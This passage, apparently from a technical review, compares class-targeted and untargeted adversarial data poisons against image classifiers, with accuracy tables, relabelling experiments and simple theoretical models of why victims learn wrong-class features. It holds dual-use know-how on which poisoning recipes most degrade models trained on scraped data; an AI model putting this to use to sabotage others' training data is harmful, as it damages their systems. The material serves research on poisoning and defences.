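The experiment supports the view that class-targeted crafting is weakened less by a change of recipe, but the 20-point gap is not the difference between the two poisons at their best. Wang and colleagues wanted a poison that would also work against learning without labels, and the plot for their choice of augmentation strength shows only the class-targeted version. An untargeted poisoner who cared about supervised training would use the ordinary recipe and get 9.6%.

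The two crafting runs of this variant also give a rough idea of the instability. Wang and colleagues' untargeted result differs from Liu and colleagues' by 5.9 points, while the two groups' class-targeted results differ by 1.2 points. This agrees with what Fowl and colleagues reported, but two runs are very few, and the victims may also have been trained differently.

### Datasets with only half of the comparison

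These two papers report only class-targeted results for the smaller datasets drawn from ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes). Both groups avoided the unstable untargeted crafting for the strongly augmented poison, and neither reports results for the ordinary untargeted poison. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data and then on data with the ordinary class-targeted poison.

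| Dataset | Chance level | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.5% → 9.5% | 94.59% → 6.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 77.4% → 3.2% | 75.55% → 3.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 53.5% → 11.3% | 63.07% → 17.55% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1% | 66.2% → 11.5% | 75.35% → 20.21% |

The two groups' CIFAR results agree well. Including the original 7.25% and the repeat at 8.15%, the four class-targeted results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 6.94% to 9.5%. This spread between laboratories is more than twice the difference that Fowl and colleagues found between the two kinds of poison.

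The class-targeted poison is weaker on the ImageNet subsets. On Mini-ImageNet, it lowers the victim's accuracy by 55 points to 20.21%, which is still about 20 times the accuracy of random guessing. The poison worked much better on the full ImageNet, where it left 1.45%, so having more classes does not by itself make it weaker. The subsets may be harder to poison because they have only about 500 training images per class, which would make the crafting model less accurate and its gradients less reliable. Untargeted results for the subsets are missing. If an untargeted poison left around half of the clean accuracy there, as it did on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the class-targeted poison would still have the advantage even where it is fairly weak.

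More recent work has mostly stopped comparing the two attacks. In its review of earlier attacks, *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) describes only the class-targeted form, under the name "Targeted Adversarial Poisoning". *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tables have one entry for adversarial poisoning, which is almost certainly the class-targeted version because it left a ResNet-18 with 3.73% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to the 3.2% and 3.94% above and far from 42.7%.

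Their tests apply the class-targeted poison to networks that the head-to-head comparisons left out. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, kept 24.21% accuracy after training on poisoned data, compared with about 11% to 12% for four deep convolutional networks. A simple two-layer network lost almost no accuracy, reaching 55.78% with poisoned data and 56.15% with clean data. These tests did not include the untargeted poison, so the measured advantage of class-targeted poisons applies only to deep convolutional networks.

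## Does the victim really learn features of the wrong class?

The victim mostly does learn features of the wrong class. A network trained on an adversarial poison picks up patterns that occur in real photographs of another class and attaches the wrong label to them. The clearest sign is that the victim's mistakes on ordinary images follow the poisoner's class mapping in reverse. Fowl and colleagues ran most of the relevant experiments, but some of these used the untargeted poison and so don't bear directly on the class-targeted case.

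### The clean originals

Fowl and colleagues found that a victim fails on clean images even though it fits the poisoned training set. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned images it had trained on, but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals. This is almost the same as its 6.25% accuracy on the test set, so training on a perturbed version of a picture does not help the victim classify the original. The poison was almost certainly the untargeted one at 8/255, because the results for all five victim architectures closely match the test accuracies for that poison.

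A change of at most 8/255 per colour value therefore determines the victim's prediction. Fowl and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual roles, because the clean images are the adversarial examples for the victim.

The 6.16% figure is also informative because it is below chance, and with 50,000 images that cannot be bad luck. The victim must be getting some information about the true class from the clean images and turning it into wrong answers. This is only a hint, because a VGG19 victim scored 10.98% in the same test, which is not below chance.

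### Mistakes that mirror the attack

The next experiment used the class-targeted poison. If the wrong-class explanation is right and the mapping sends cats to frogs, the victim should learn to link the added frog patterns with the label "cat" and therefore classify clean frogs as cats.

Fowl and colleagues compared a heatmap of the crafting model's predictions for the perturbed images with one of the victim's predictions for clean test images. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes. Fowl and colleagues give the example of dogs perturbed towards cats, which leads the victim to mistake clean cats for dogs. Their actual mapping sent dogs to ships, so the corresponding mistake would be to take a clean ship for a dog.

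If the victim learns features of the wrong class, an attack that perturbs cats toward frogs should make it misclassify frogs as cats. If the perturbations only blurred the boundary between the two classes, one would expect errors in both directions. A shift of three places can separate these explanations because it does not also perturb frogs toward cats. A mapping that swapped classes in pairs could not, since both explanations would then predict errors in both directions.

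These mistakes are also evidence against the idea that the perturbations are just arbitrary tags for each class. A clean image of a frog contains no tag, so we would not expect a victim that had learned only the tags to classify it as a cat in particular.

### New labels for the same images

If the perturbations carry features of the wrong class, relabeling the images to match the perturbations should make the poison usable as training data. Fowl and colleagues kept the poisoned images and replaced each label with the crafting model's prediction. They tried hard labels, which give only the most probable class, and soft labels, which give the probabilities of all ten classes. The baseline figures show that they used the untargeted poison. The last column of the table comes from a control experiment with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

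| Victim | Original labels | Hard new labels | Soft new labels | SVHN with hard new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 78.98% | 75.69% | 30.19% |
| VGG19 | 10.98% | 74.95% | 75.88% | 31.13% |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03% | 77.72% | 73.57% | 40.71% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.16% | 78.55% | 70.26% | 40.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11% | 74.33% | 69.46% | 34.18% |

Relabelling the poisoned images with the crafting model's hard labels raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 6.25% to 78.98%, about 16 points below normal training. The pixels were the same in both cases, so the images being unnatural cannot be the only cause of the poison's effect. However, a scraper can't use relabelling as a defence, because it requires the crafting model, which the poisoner trained on clean data.

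The improvement might also come from the new labels. They come from a network that can already classify CIFAR-10, so they might pass on some of its knowledge even if the perturbations contained nothing useful. Fowl and colleagues tested this by labelling each of the house numbers with the CIFAR-10 class that the crafting model predicted. A ResNet-18 trained on them reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is far below 78.98% but three times chance, so the labels evidently do pass on some knowledge. The control may understate the effect, since house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles.

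Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a closer control in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images but added a term to the attack that kept a group of other, identically trained networks predicting the original class, so the perturbations fooled the attacked model and few others. Networks trained on these images with the target labels reached 11.3% accuracy when the targets were random and 7.8% when they followed a fixed rule. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% and 33.4%. So a new network learns almost nothing from CIFAR-10 perturbations that merely fool one model. The perturbations must also contain something that other networks respond to.

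Four of the five victims learned less from soft labels than from hard labels, even though soft labels contain more information about the crafting model. This also suggests that the improvement does not come mainly from copying the crafting model.

### Recognising cats without cat pictures

Fowl and colleagues then returned to class-targeted perturbations and labelled each image with its target class. They trained one network on the whole relabelled set and another on the same set without the cat images. The second network could still recognise clean cat images in the test set.

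Given the shift of three, the training images labelled "cat" were perturbed airplanes. Unlike dogs, airplanes don't have fur, ears or legs that might help a network recognise cats, so the useful information must have come almost entirely from the perturbations.

The network failed on clean frogs, though. Its training set had no images labelled "frog", because the perturbed cats that carried that label had been removed. The network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, which was the label on the perturbed frog pictures. It had therefore learned to use the visible frog as well as the truck pattern added to it. In a real poison, which keeps the original labels, the victim learns from both the visible frog, which is a correct cue, and the truck pattern, which is misleading.

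### The earlier experiment with random and fixed targets

The relabelling method comes from Ilyas and colleagues. Their models scored about 20 points higher on clean CIFAR-10 images when target classes were random than when they followed a fixed rule. The gap was similar on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, with 87.9% accuracy for random targets and 64.4% for the fixed rule.

The gap arises because the visible content of the images perfectly predicts the training labels under a fixed rule but not under random targets. With random targets, pictures of dogs receive all sorts of labels, so the network has to rely on the perturbation. With a fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learns from the visible dog as well as the perturbation will then make more mistakes on clean test images, because it has learned to associate dogs with the wrong label.

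The fixed rule is a stricter test than random targets. With random targets, a perturbation could slightly shift visible features toward the new class, and a later analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that such leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, relying on visible features leads the network to the wrong class, so it can only do well by using other features.

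*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated the experiment with a different network and three limits on the perturbation. The first limited the largest change to any pixel, as poisoning attacks do. The second limited the overall length of the change, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and the third limited the number of pixels changed. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

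| Source | Random targets | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limit on overall length | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limit on each pixel | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limit on the number of pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |

The fixed-rule column also roughly indicates how often a class-targeted poison causes the mistake expected from its mapping. The poison pairs each perturbed image $x+\delta$ with its original label $y$, while the relabelled set pairs the same image with $g(y)$, so the two sets differ only in the names of the classes. Those names don't affect how a newly initialised network trains, so it learns the same thing from both sets, apart from random variation between training runs. If the network trained on the relabelled set correctly classifies a clean frog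 as "frog", the network trained on the poison classifies it as "cat".

The fixed-rule accuracy is therefore the share of clean test images that the corresponding victim assigns to the wrong class predicted by the mapping. This share ranges from a third to a half for all attacks except the one that changes only a few pixels. It would be 10% if the victim's answers were unrelated to the image. The share may be different for Fowl and colleagues' poison because they used a different attack. Still, these results suggest that many of a victim's errors could fall outside the predicted pairs, and that the two heatmaps may not match completely.

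The effect also depends on the dataset. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the perturbation limited at each pixel, Kumano and colleagues' networks reached 89.1% accuracy with random targets but only 10.3% with the fixed rule. The perturbations contained plenty of information about the digits, but under the fixed rule it apparently could not outweigh the digits' visible shapes. Perturbations seem more likely to outweigh the visible content in photographs.

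### What theory can prove

Kumano and colleagues also proved that a simple network can learn the right classes from mislabelled adversarial examples. They consider two classes, with labels $y_n=\pm1$, and a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images $x_n$ are nearly orthogonal, which means that their pixel vectors hardly overlap, and that training continues indefinitely. The trained network then classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of $\langle q,z\rangle$, where

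$$q=\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

and the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. A perturbation of length ε towards a target class $t_n=\pm1$ is

$$\eta_n=\varepsilon\, t_n\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

Each perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It looks like noise but contains information about the whole dataset.

A second network trained on the images $x_n+\eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$ classifies $z$ by the sign of

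$$\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\mu_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\lVert q\rVert},$$

with new positive weights $\mu_n$. The first term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always favours the answer that the original network would give. When the targets are random, the contributions to the first term tend to cancel. With enough images and pixels, the second term wins for most inputs, and the new network agrees with the original one. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images. When the targets depend on the true class, the two terms can grow at the same rate, so there is no such guarantee. This fits the lower accuracies in the fixed-rule column.

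The same algebra can describe a poison. The labels are now the true ones, $y_n$, and the perturbations point to the other class, $-y_n$, which gives

$$\frac{\sum_n \mu_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\mu_n}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

The visible images contribute a term that favours the right answer, and the perturbations contribute one that favours the wrong answer. If the perturbation term is larger, the victim gives the opposite of the original network's answer. The theorem for random targets does not establish which term is larger here. It also cannot explain why class-targeted poisons do better than untargeted ones, because with two classes there is only one wrong class, so the two attacks have the same goal.

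The assumptions are also far from practice. To keep the perturbed images nearly orthogonal, the perturbation length ε must be of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ images with $d$ pixel values, but typical attacks use a length of order $\sqrt d$. With 50,000 training images, the typical length is more than 200 times as large, ignoring constants.

A second paper by the same group, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes several of these restrictions. Its analysis allows any distribution of images, perturbations of any size made with a single ordinary gradient step, and any training time. But it requires a very wide network, and it guarantees agreement only for inputs that meet certain conditions, such as being far enough from the decision boundary. It also still covers only two classes and two-layer networks. Kumano and colleagues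 note that it deals with low-level features, meaning sums of raw images, whereas deep networks usually respond to more abstract patterns. For the networks used in poisoning research, the evidence is still experimental.

### Perturbations without real features

Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one particular network and contain no features that another network could use. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and estimated how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. They compared this change with the typical difference between predictions for clean images of the two classes involved. If the change was less than a tenth of that difference, they judged that the perturbation made little use of real features.

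By this measure, 39.6% of the successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a bound of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the larger of the two usual bounds, nearly all perturbations affect features that independently trained networks share. At 4/255, a noticeable minority may not, which may partly explain why poisons are weaker there. Crawford and colleagues used a targeted attack with 100 steps and a random target for each image, so the figures for an untargeted poison could differ.

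Fowl and colleagues craft their poisons through random crops and flips, which probably reduces the number of bugs further by selecting against those that don't survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial images with a perturbation bound of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the examples designed not to fool other networks went back to their original label.

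Non-robust features don't seem to be limited to small photographs of animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images, although that doesn't show that a poison would work equally well on them.

### What the victim's inner layers retain

If a victim learns real features and attaches the wrong labels to them, its inner layers should still be useful once someone corrects the labels. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, using a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison. They replaced the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores, and trained only the new layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

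Accuracy on clean test images rose to 69.99%. The same procedure gave 35.97% with a network whose inner layers were still randomly initialized, so poisoned training had clearly taught those layers useful features. The features kept improving throughout poisoned training, even as the victim's test accuracy fell below chance.

With Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, which makes images seem already learned, the new last layer reached only 39.56% accuracy. With a poison that gave all images of a class the same random pattern, it reached 66.79%, almost as much as with the adversarial poison. But that was the best result from any point in training, and it came early, before the random patterns had degraded the features. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the results differ because adversarial perturbations, unlike synthetic noise, correspond to features that networks really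 use.

This test can't show where the useful features came from. Some may have come from the visible content of the images, which is correctly labeled in a poison. The pattern of mistakes in the heatmaps is better evidence that the perturbations contributed wrong-class features.

Retraining the last layer isn't a good way to recover the data either. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82.30% accuracy. The training recipes differed, but a scraper with that many clean images would probably do better to ignore the poisoned ones.

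### Are the features "spurious"?

In machine learning, a spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere. For example, if every horse picture in a training set has the same watermark, a network may learn to recognise horses by the watermark and then fail on horse pictures without it.

The poison creates a spurious link between frog patterns and the label "cat", which holds only in the poisoned data. The frog patterns themselves are good evidence of frogs in ordinary photographs, so "mislabelled features" would be a more accurate name than "spurious features".

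The distinction helps to explain why a poisoned network can do worse than chance. The watermark is missing from ordinary horse pictures, so the network must rely on whatever else it has learned. But the frog patterns are present in ordinary frog pictures, where they make the network more likely to predict "cat". The strength of this effect may depend on how consistently the poison pairs the patterns with that label, and on how easily the network can tell the perturbations of different classes apart.

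## Why would a fixed class mapping mislead a model more than mixed targets?

A fixed class mapping probably does more harm because the planted pattern then predicts the training label perfectly. If frog patterns appear in every cat picture and in no other training picture, the victim model can learn to predict "cat" whenever they are present. In an untargeted poison, the pattern is a less reliable predictor because cats may receive frog, deer or dog patterns, or several classes may receive the same ones. This explanation fits the accuracy results well, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would confirm it for ordinary training. There are also two rival accounts of what goes wrong in an untargeted poison.

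### The argument and its premises

The explanation that Fowl and colleagues give for adversarial poisons comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the poisoned training set, the planted pattern predicts the label.
2. The victim therefore learns to rely on the pattern.
3. Clean test images of another class contain the same pattern.
4. The victim therefore gives those images the wrong label.

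The premise that the victim model relies on the pattern needs the most support, because the visible cat predicts the label "cat" just as well. A network could fit the training set perfectly using either the pattern or the cat.

In practice, networks often rely on the pattern. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested ResNet-18s trained with four poisons that give each class its own artificial perturbation. The networks correctly classified 86% to 100% of unseen test images that carried their own class's perturbation, but only 0% to 6% when the images carried the next class's perturbation. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that when a perturbation was moved from one image onto a clean image of a different class, the network predicted the class that the perturbation came from.

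*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) connects this behaviour to two known tendencies of neural networks. Simplicity bias is a preference for the simplest feature that predicts the label. Gradient starvation occurs when one feature has already reduced the loss, leaving little gradient for learning other features. The paper illustrates simplicity bias with a dataset in which each input is a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 picture, and both halves predict the label. A VGG-16 reached 99.9% accuracy on this dataset, but only 49.1% when the digits were randomised. That is no better than guessing between the two classes, so the network had learned nothing useful from the pictures.

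A victim model doesn't always learn the shortcut, though. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 84.10% accuracy when fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images, 61.82% on images with error-minimising noise, and 82.72% on images with one later variant of that noise. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy fell steadily. A network that already has good visual features apparently relies less on a planted one. None of the poisons in this comparison was adversarial, so the result may not carry over exactly to adversarial poisons.

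Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that the premise about clean test images also matters. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images towards their own class, so that cats received extra cat patterns. Such a pattern predicts the label perfectly, but in clean images it points to the right class. A ResNet-18 trained on this data reached 61.35% accuracy, compared with 15.70% when they pushed each class towards a fixed wrong class, and 94.62% with clean data. A reliable pattern therefore does far more harm when it belongs to another class, but it does some harm even when it belongs to the correct one, perhaps because the model learns to rely on stronger cat patterns than real photographs contain.

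### Scatter or concentration?

A class mapping guarantees that each planted pattern goes with exactly one label. An untargeted attack could break this link in two opposite ways.

On the scatter account, an untargeted attack pushes images of the same class toward many different wrong classes. Some cats receive frog patterns, while others receive dog or deer patterns. Some birds also receive frog patterns, so a frog pattern is consistent with several labels. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) defends a version of this view, arguing that a poison works when all images of a class share one wrong target and different classes have different targets.

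Fowl and colleagues propose nearly the opposite explanation for ImageNet, where they report that untargeted attacks can produce a "concentrated attack matrix", meaning that the perturbed images end up in relatively few classes. If a hundred classes all receive the same pattern, it cannot help the victim model tell those classes apart, so the model may not learn to use it. In an appendix, they show the attack matrix of an untargeted CIFAR-10 poison whose targets were well distributed, which they suggest is important for success. By "well distributed" they mean that the attack did not push every class into the same one. Scattering the images of a single class across several targets is different, and should make a poison weaker.

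Both accounts are hypotheses. Fowl and colleagues don't show the ImageNet matrix, and they didn't test whether the victim ignores the patterns. For CIFAR-10, they show only one heatmap and no failed poison to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the distribution of targets made the difference. They also suspect that untargeted poisons vary so much in strength because each random start leads the images to different classes, but to check this they would need matrices from runs that produced strong and weak poisons.

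Evidence from ordinary attacks on ImageNet is mixed. Ozbulak and colleagues found that perturbed dog pictures are mostly misclassified as other dogs, and that smaller groups show the same tendency. Of the adversarial examples made from bird pictures, 71% were classified as another bird, and 51% of those made from feline pictures were classified as another feline. With 59 bird classes and 13 feline classes, errors spread evenly over all classes would give about 6% and 1%. This looks more like errors scattering among similar classes than collecting in a few. However, those attacks used larger perturbations than a poison does, and the figures come from networks other than the one attacked.

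*Almost for Free* (2026) shows that an attack can push many images into the same wrong class without targeting it. The attack applies one image filter to many ImageNet pictures. Under a strict distortion limit, 39.1% of the successful attacks made a ResNet predict "window screen". Under a looser limit, 20.1% produced "swing" and 10.4% "mountain bike". A uniform spread would give each class 0.1%. But a shared filter changes every picture in a similar way, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, so the wrong predictions caused by an adversarial poison may be much less concentrated.

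An attack can also scatter and concentrate pictures at the same time. It might spread the pictures of one dog breed over five other breeds, while a few breeds receive most of the pictures from all the others.

### How much the pattern reveals about the label

A single quantity captures both problems. Let $Y$ be an image's training label and $T$ the class whose pattern the attack planted in it. The mutual information between them is

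$$I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y).$$

Here $H(T)$, the entropy of $T$, is our uncertainty, in bits, about the planted class before we see the label. It equals $\log_2 n$ if there are $n$ equally likely classes. $H(T\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the label. Scatter lowers $I(T;Y)$ by increasing $H(T\mid Y)$, because we can no longer tell which pattern a picture received from knowing that it shows a cat. Concentration lowers $I(T;Y)$ by decreasing $H(T)$, because there are fewer possible patterns.

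The table shows this calculation for ten classes of equal size. The four attacks are hypothetical, not measured attack matrices. In the scattered cases, every class is a target equally often.

| Where the attack sends the images | $H(T)$ | $H(T\mid Y)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Label guessed correctly from $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one target per class, all different | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 100% |
| three targets per class, evenly | 3.32 | 1.58 | 1.74 | 33% |
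| two classes that absorb five each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| all nine wrong classes, evenly | 3.32 | 3.17 | 0.15 | 11% |

With two absorbing classes, $H(T\mid Y)$ is zero, so each class has a single fixed target, just as under a permutation. But the pattern is less informative about the label than when each class has three targets. A fixed target for each class is therefore not enough. The targets must also differ between classes, which the phrase "one consistent wrong feature per class" leaves out.

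This quantity matters for training because it limits how far the victim can lower its loss by using the pattern alone. The lowest possible cross-entropy for a model that sees only $T$ is

$$H(Y\mid T)=H(Y)-I(T;Y).$$

With ten balanced classes, a model that guesses uniformly has a training loss of 2.30, measured in natural logarithms. Using the pattern alone, it can reach 0 under the permutation, 1.10 with three targets per class, 1.61 with two absorbing classes and 2.20 with nine targets per class. The pattern is therefore enough to fit the training set under the permutation. In the other cases, the model must also use the visible picture, which is a correct cue. This could explain why a model trained on an untargeted ImageNet poison still recognises so many clean images.

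Concentration has another effect that the mutual information doesn't fully reflect. If every poison is perturbed toward frog or truck, the poisoner never adds patterns of the other eight classes. The victim then doesn't learn to associate the horse patterns in a clean horse, for example, with any wrong label. Only clean frogs and trucks contain patterns that it has learned to associate with wrong labels, and it associates each class's patterns equally with five labels.

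$I(T;Y)$ measures only how well the pattern predicts the label, not how strong the pattern is or how easily a network can learn it. The poison that adds cat patterns to cats also reaches the maximum of 3.32 bits if the attack succeeds on every image, yet it is much weaker than a class-targeted poison. A pattern with low mutual information may still be harmful. Even when the attack scatters images over all nine wrong classes, frog patterns never appear with the label "frog", so a victim could in principle learn to treat them as evidence against "frog". Whether networks learn from such weak negative evidence is an empirical question.

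### An exact model with two classes

Tao and colleagues work out how a wrong-class pattern misleads a victim in a dataset simple enough for exact calculation. It has two equally common classes, $y=\pm1$, and each input has $d+1$ numerical features:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta).$$

The first feature has an average of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and represents robust content such as the visible shape of an animal. The remaining $d$ features represent non-robust patterns. Their averages are only $\pm\eta$, so each predicts the class poorly on its own, but there are many of them. The noise in every feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier for clean data takes the sign of $\mu^\top x$, so it uses all the features.

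Suppose that the poisoner may move each feature by up to $2\eta$. That is just enough to reverse the averages of the weak features, which gives the poisoned class average

$$\hat\mu_1=(1,-\eta,\dots,-\eta).$$

A victim that learns the best classifier for the poisoned data takes the sign of $\hat\mu_1^\top x$. On a clean input, the robust feature contributes 1 on average towards the right answer, and each weak feature contributes $\eta^2$ towards the wrong one. Write $k=d\eta^2$ for the combined pull of the weak features. The total then has a mean of $1-k$ and a variance of $\sigma^2(1+k)$, so the victim's accuracy on clean data is

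$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-k}{\sigma\sqrt{1+k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. When $k$ is greater than 1, the weak features together outweigh the robust one, and the victim is wrong more often than right. This is how a model can end up below chance without any single feature having changed much.

Theorem 2 in the paper compares this poison with one that strengthens the weak features in the correct direction, giving an average of $\hat\mu_2=(1,3\eta,\dots,3\eta)$. For every positive $\eta$, the victim's error on clean data is lowest after clean training, higher with the strengthened features and highest with the reversed ones. The table gives the accuracies that follow from the paper's formulas for $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the values in the paper's example.

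| Weak features ($d$) | Clean training | Strengthened features | Reversed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 15.9% |

Strengthening the features makes the victim rely on them too heavily, but they still indicate the correct class, so accuracy recovers as the number of features grows. When the features are reversed, each additional one lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is likewise higher with perturbations towards the true class (61.35%) than with perturbations towards a fixed wrong class (15.70%).

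The model assumes that the victim finds the best classifier for the poisoned data, and therefore that it uses the planted pattern. With only two classes, untargeted and class-targeted poisons are also equivalent in the model, as they are in the two-class theory of Kumano and colleagues. Both push each example toward the only other class, so $I(T;Y)$ is 1 bit for both. The mapping can only make a difference with three or more classes.

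### Extending the model to more classes

A simplified extension without noise shows how scatter and concentration might weaken a poison differently. This calculation is not a result from the literature. Each class has one robust feature of size 1 and its own group of $d$ weak features of size $\eta$. The poisoner erases the weak features of an image's true class and writes those of the target class with strength $s$. The victim stores the average training image for each label and gives a test image the label whose average has the largest inner product with it.

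Take a clean frog. The average for the label "frog" contains the robust frog feature, so that label scores 1. Under a mapping that sends cats to frogs, the average for "cat" contains the weak frog features, so "cat" scores

$$a=d\,s\,\eta.$$

The victim classifies the frog as a cat if $a$ is greater than 1. If every class has $m$ targets, the average for "cat" contains the frog features at only $1/m$ of their strength. The score becomes $a/m$, and the victim misclassifies the frog only if $a$ is greater than $m$. With a few absorbing classes, the condition is again $a>1$, but it applies only to clean images of those classes. The victim classifies clean images of all other classes correctly, however strong the perturbations are.

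In this model, a larger perturbation bound can make up for scatter but not for concentration. The CIFAR-10 results fit scatter, since the untargeted poison lagged well behind at 4/255 but had caught up by 8/255. The ImageNet results look more like concentration, because doubling the bound lowered accuracy by only another 8.44 points. But scatter over very many classes could produce the same result if even 8/255 was too small to overcome it.

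The damage on ImageNet is hard to explain if the untargeted attack concentrated on very few classes. At 8/255, the untargeted poison removed about 45% of the victim's clean accuracy. If all of this loss came from clean images that carried a planted pattern, and the victim would otherwise recognise all classes about equally well, the attack must have planted the patterns of at least 45% of the classes. So either the attack planted the patterns of several hundred classes, or much of the loss had another cause.

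An untargeted attack may lower accuracy by removing correct patterns, since it weakens the evidence for the true class in every image. In the extended model, erasing the weak features without writing new ones causes no mistakes, because the robust feature remains. In the two-class model, reducing the weak features to zero leaves only the robust feature, which gives 84.1% accuracy for $\sigma=1$, lower than a clean model's accuracy but far from collapse. Removal could therefore explain a moderate loss, but a fall to almost zero accuracy seems to require patterns that point to a wrong label. Real networks may depend on non-robust patterns more than this model does, in which case removal would reduce their accuracy more.

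### Why the gap could grow with the number of classes

Fowl and colleagues attribute the large class-targeted advantage on ImageNet to its many labels. More labels could make an untargeted attack's targets less consistent. In a ten-class dataset, each class has at most nine possible wrong targets, and one of them may well dominate. With a thousand classes, many of them closely related, small differences between two pictures of the same breed can lead to different targets. More labels could also let more classes share the same few targets. If 50 of 1,000 classes each serve as the target for 20 classes, the planted pattern identifies the label only 5% of the time, and clean images from the other 950 classes carry no planted pattern.

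The victim also needs enough examples to learn that a frog pattern goes with the label "cat". On CIFAR-10, scattering a class's 5,000 training images over three targets still leaves about 1,667 per target. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so the same scatter leaves about 167, while a class-targeted poison gives all 500 the same target. This might help explain why the gap on CIFAR-100 is almost as large as on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes.

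With more classes, a class-targeted poison also requires the victim to learn more separate pairings, a thousand in the case of ImageNet. The poison evidently still worked there. But the argument about labels doesn't by itself show that the gap must grow with the number of classes, and the datasets differ in other ways.

### The closest thing to a controlled test

To test the explanation directly, one would keep the attack the same and change only the rule for choosing the targets. Wang and colleagues came close to this in their 2021 paper. They used CIFAR-10 and a targeted PGD attack with 200 steps, and compared five rules:

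- a random class for each image
- the class that the crafting model considers least likely for that image
- the wrong class that it considers most likely
- the next class in the numbering, for all images of a class
- a swap between neighbouring classes in the numbering, for all images of a class

Only the two fixed mappings damaged the victim model, not the three rules that chose a target class separately for each image. The fixed mappings lowered the model's robust accuracy (its accuracy on test images under a fresh adversarial attack) to between 30% and 35%, compared with about 50% for a model trained on clean data.

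The attack minimised the same kind of loss in all five cases, including when it targeted the most likely wrong class, which is where an untargeted attack tends to end up. That rule's failure therefore can't come from the difference between raising one loss and lowering another. The random rule draws its targets from all ten classes, including the true one, so the targets carry no information about the true class and $I(T;Y)$ is zero apart from chance variation in the sample.

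However, the experiment does not settle the question for victims trained in the ordinary way. Both the crafting model and the victim were adversarially trained, so they used features that survive small perturbations. The poison's bound was 32/255, four times the larger of the usual bounds. A poison that fails against adversarial training may still work against ordinary training, as untargeted poisons do on CIFAR-10, so the image-by-image rules can't fail as completely outside this setting.

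The paper also compares different permutations, using a stronger version of the poison that updates the crafting model along with the perturbations. The victim models again underwent adversarial training.

| Mapping | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no poison | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| next class in the numbering | 56.52% | 0.57% |
| swap neighbours in the numbering | 54.92% | 2.96% |
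| swap dissimilar classes | 55.91% | 5.95% |
| swap similar classes | 63.69% | 7.92% |

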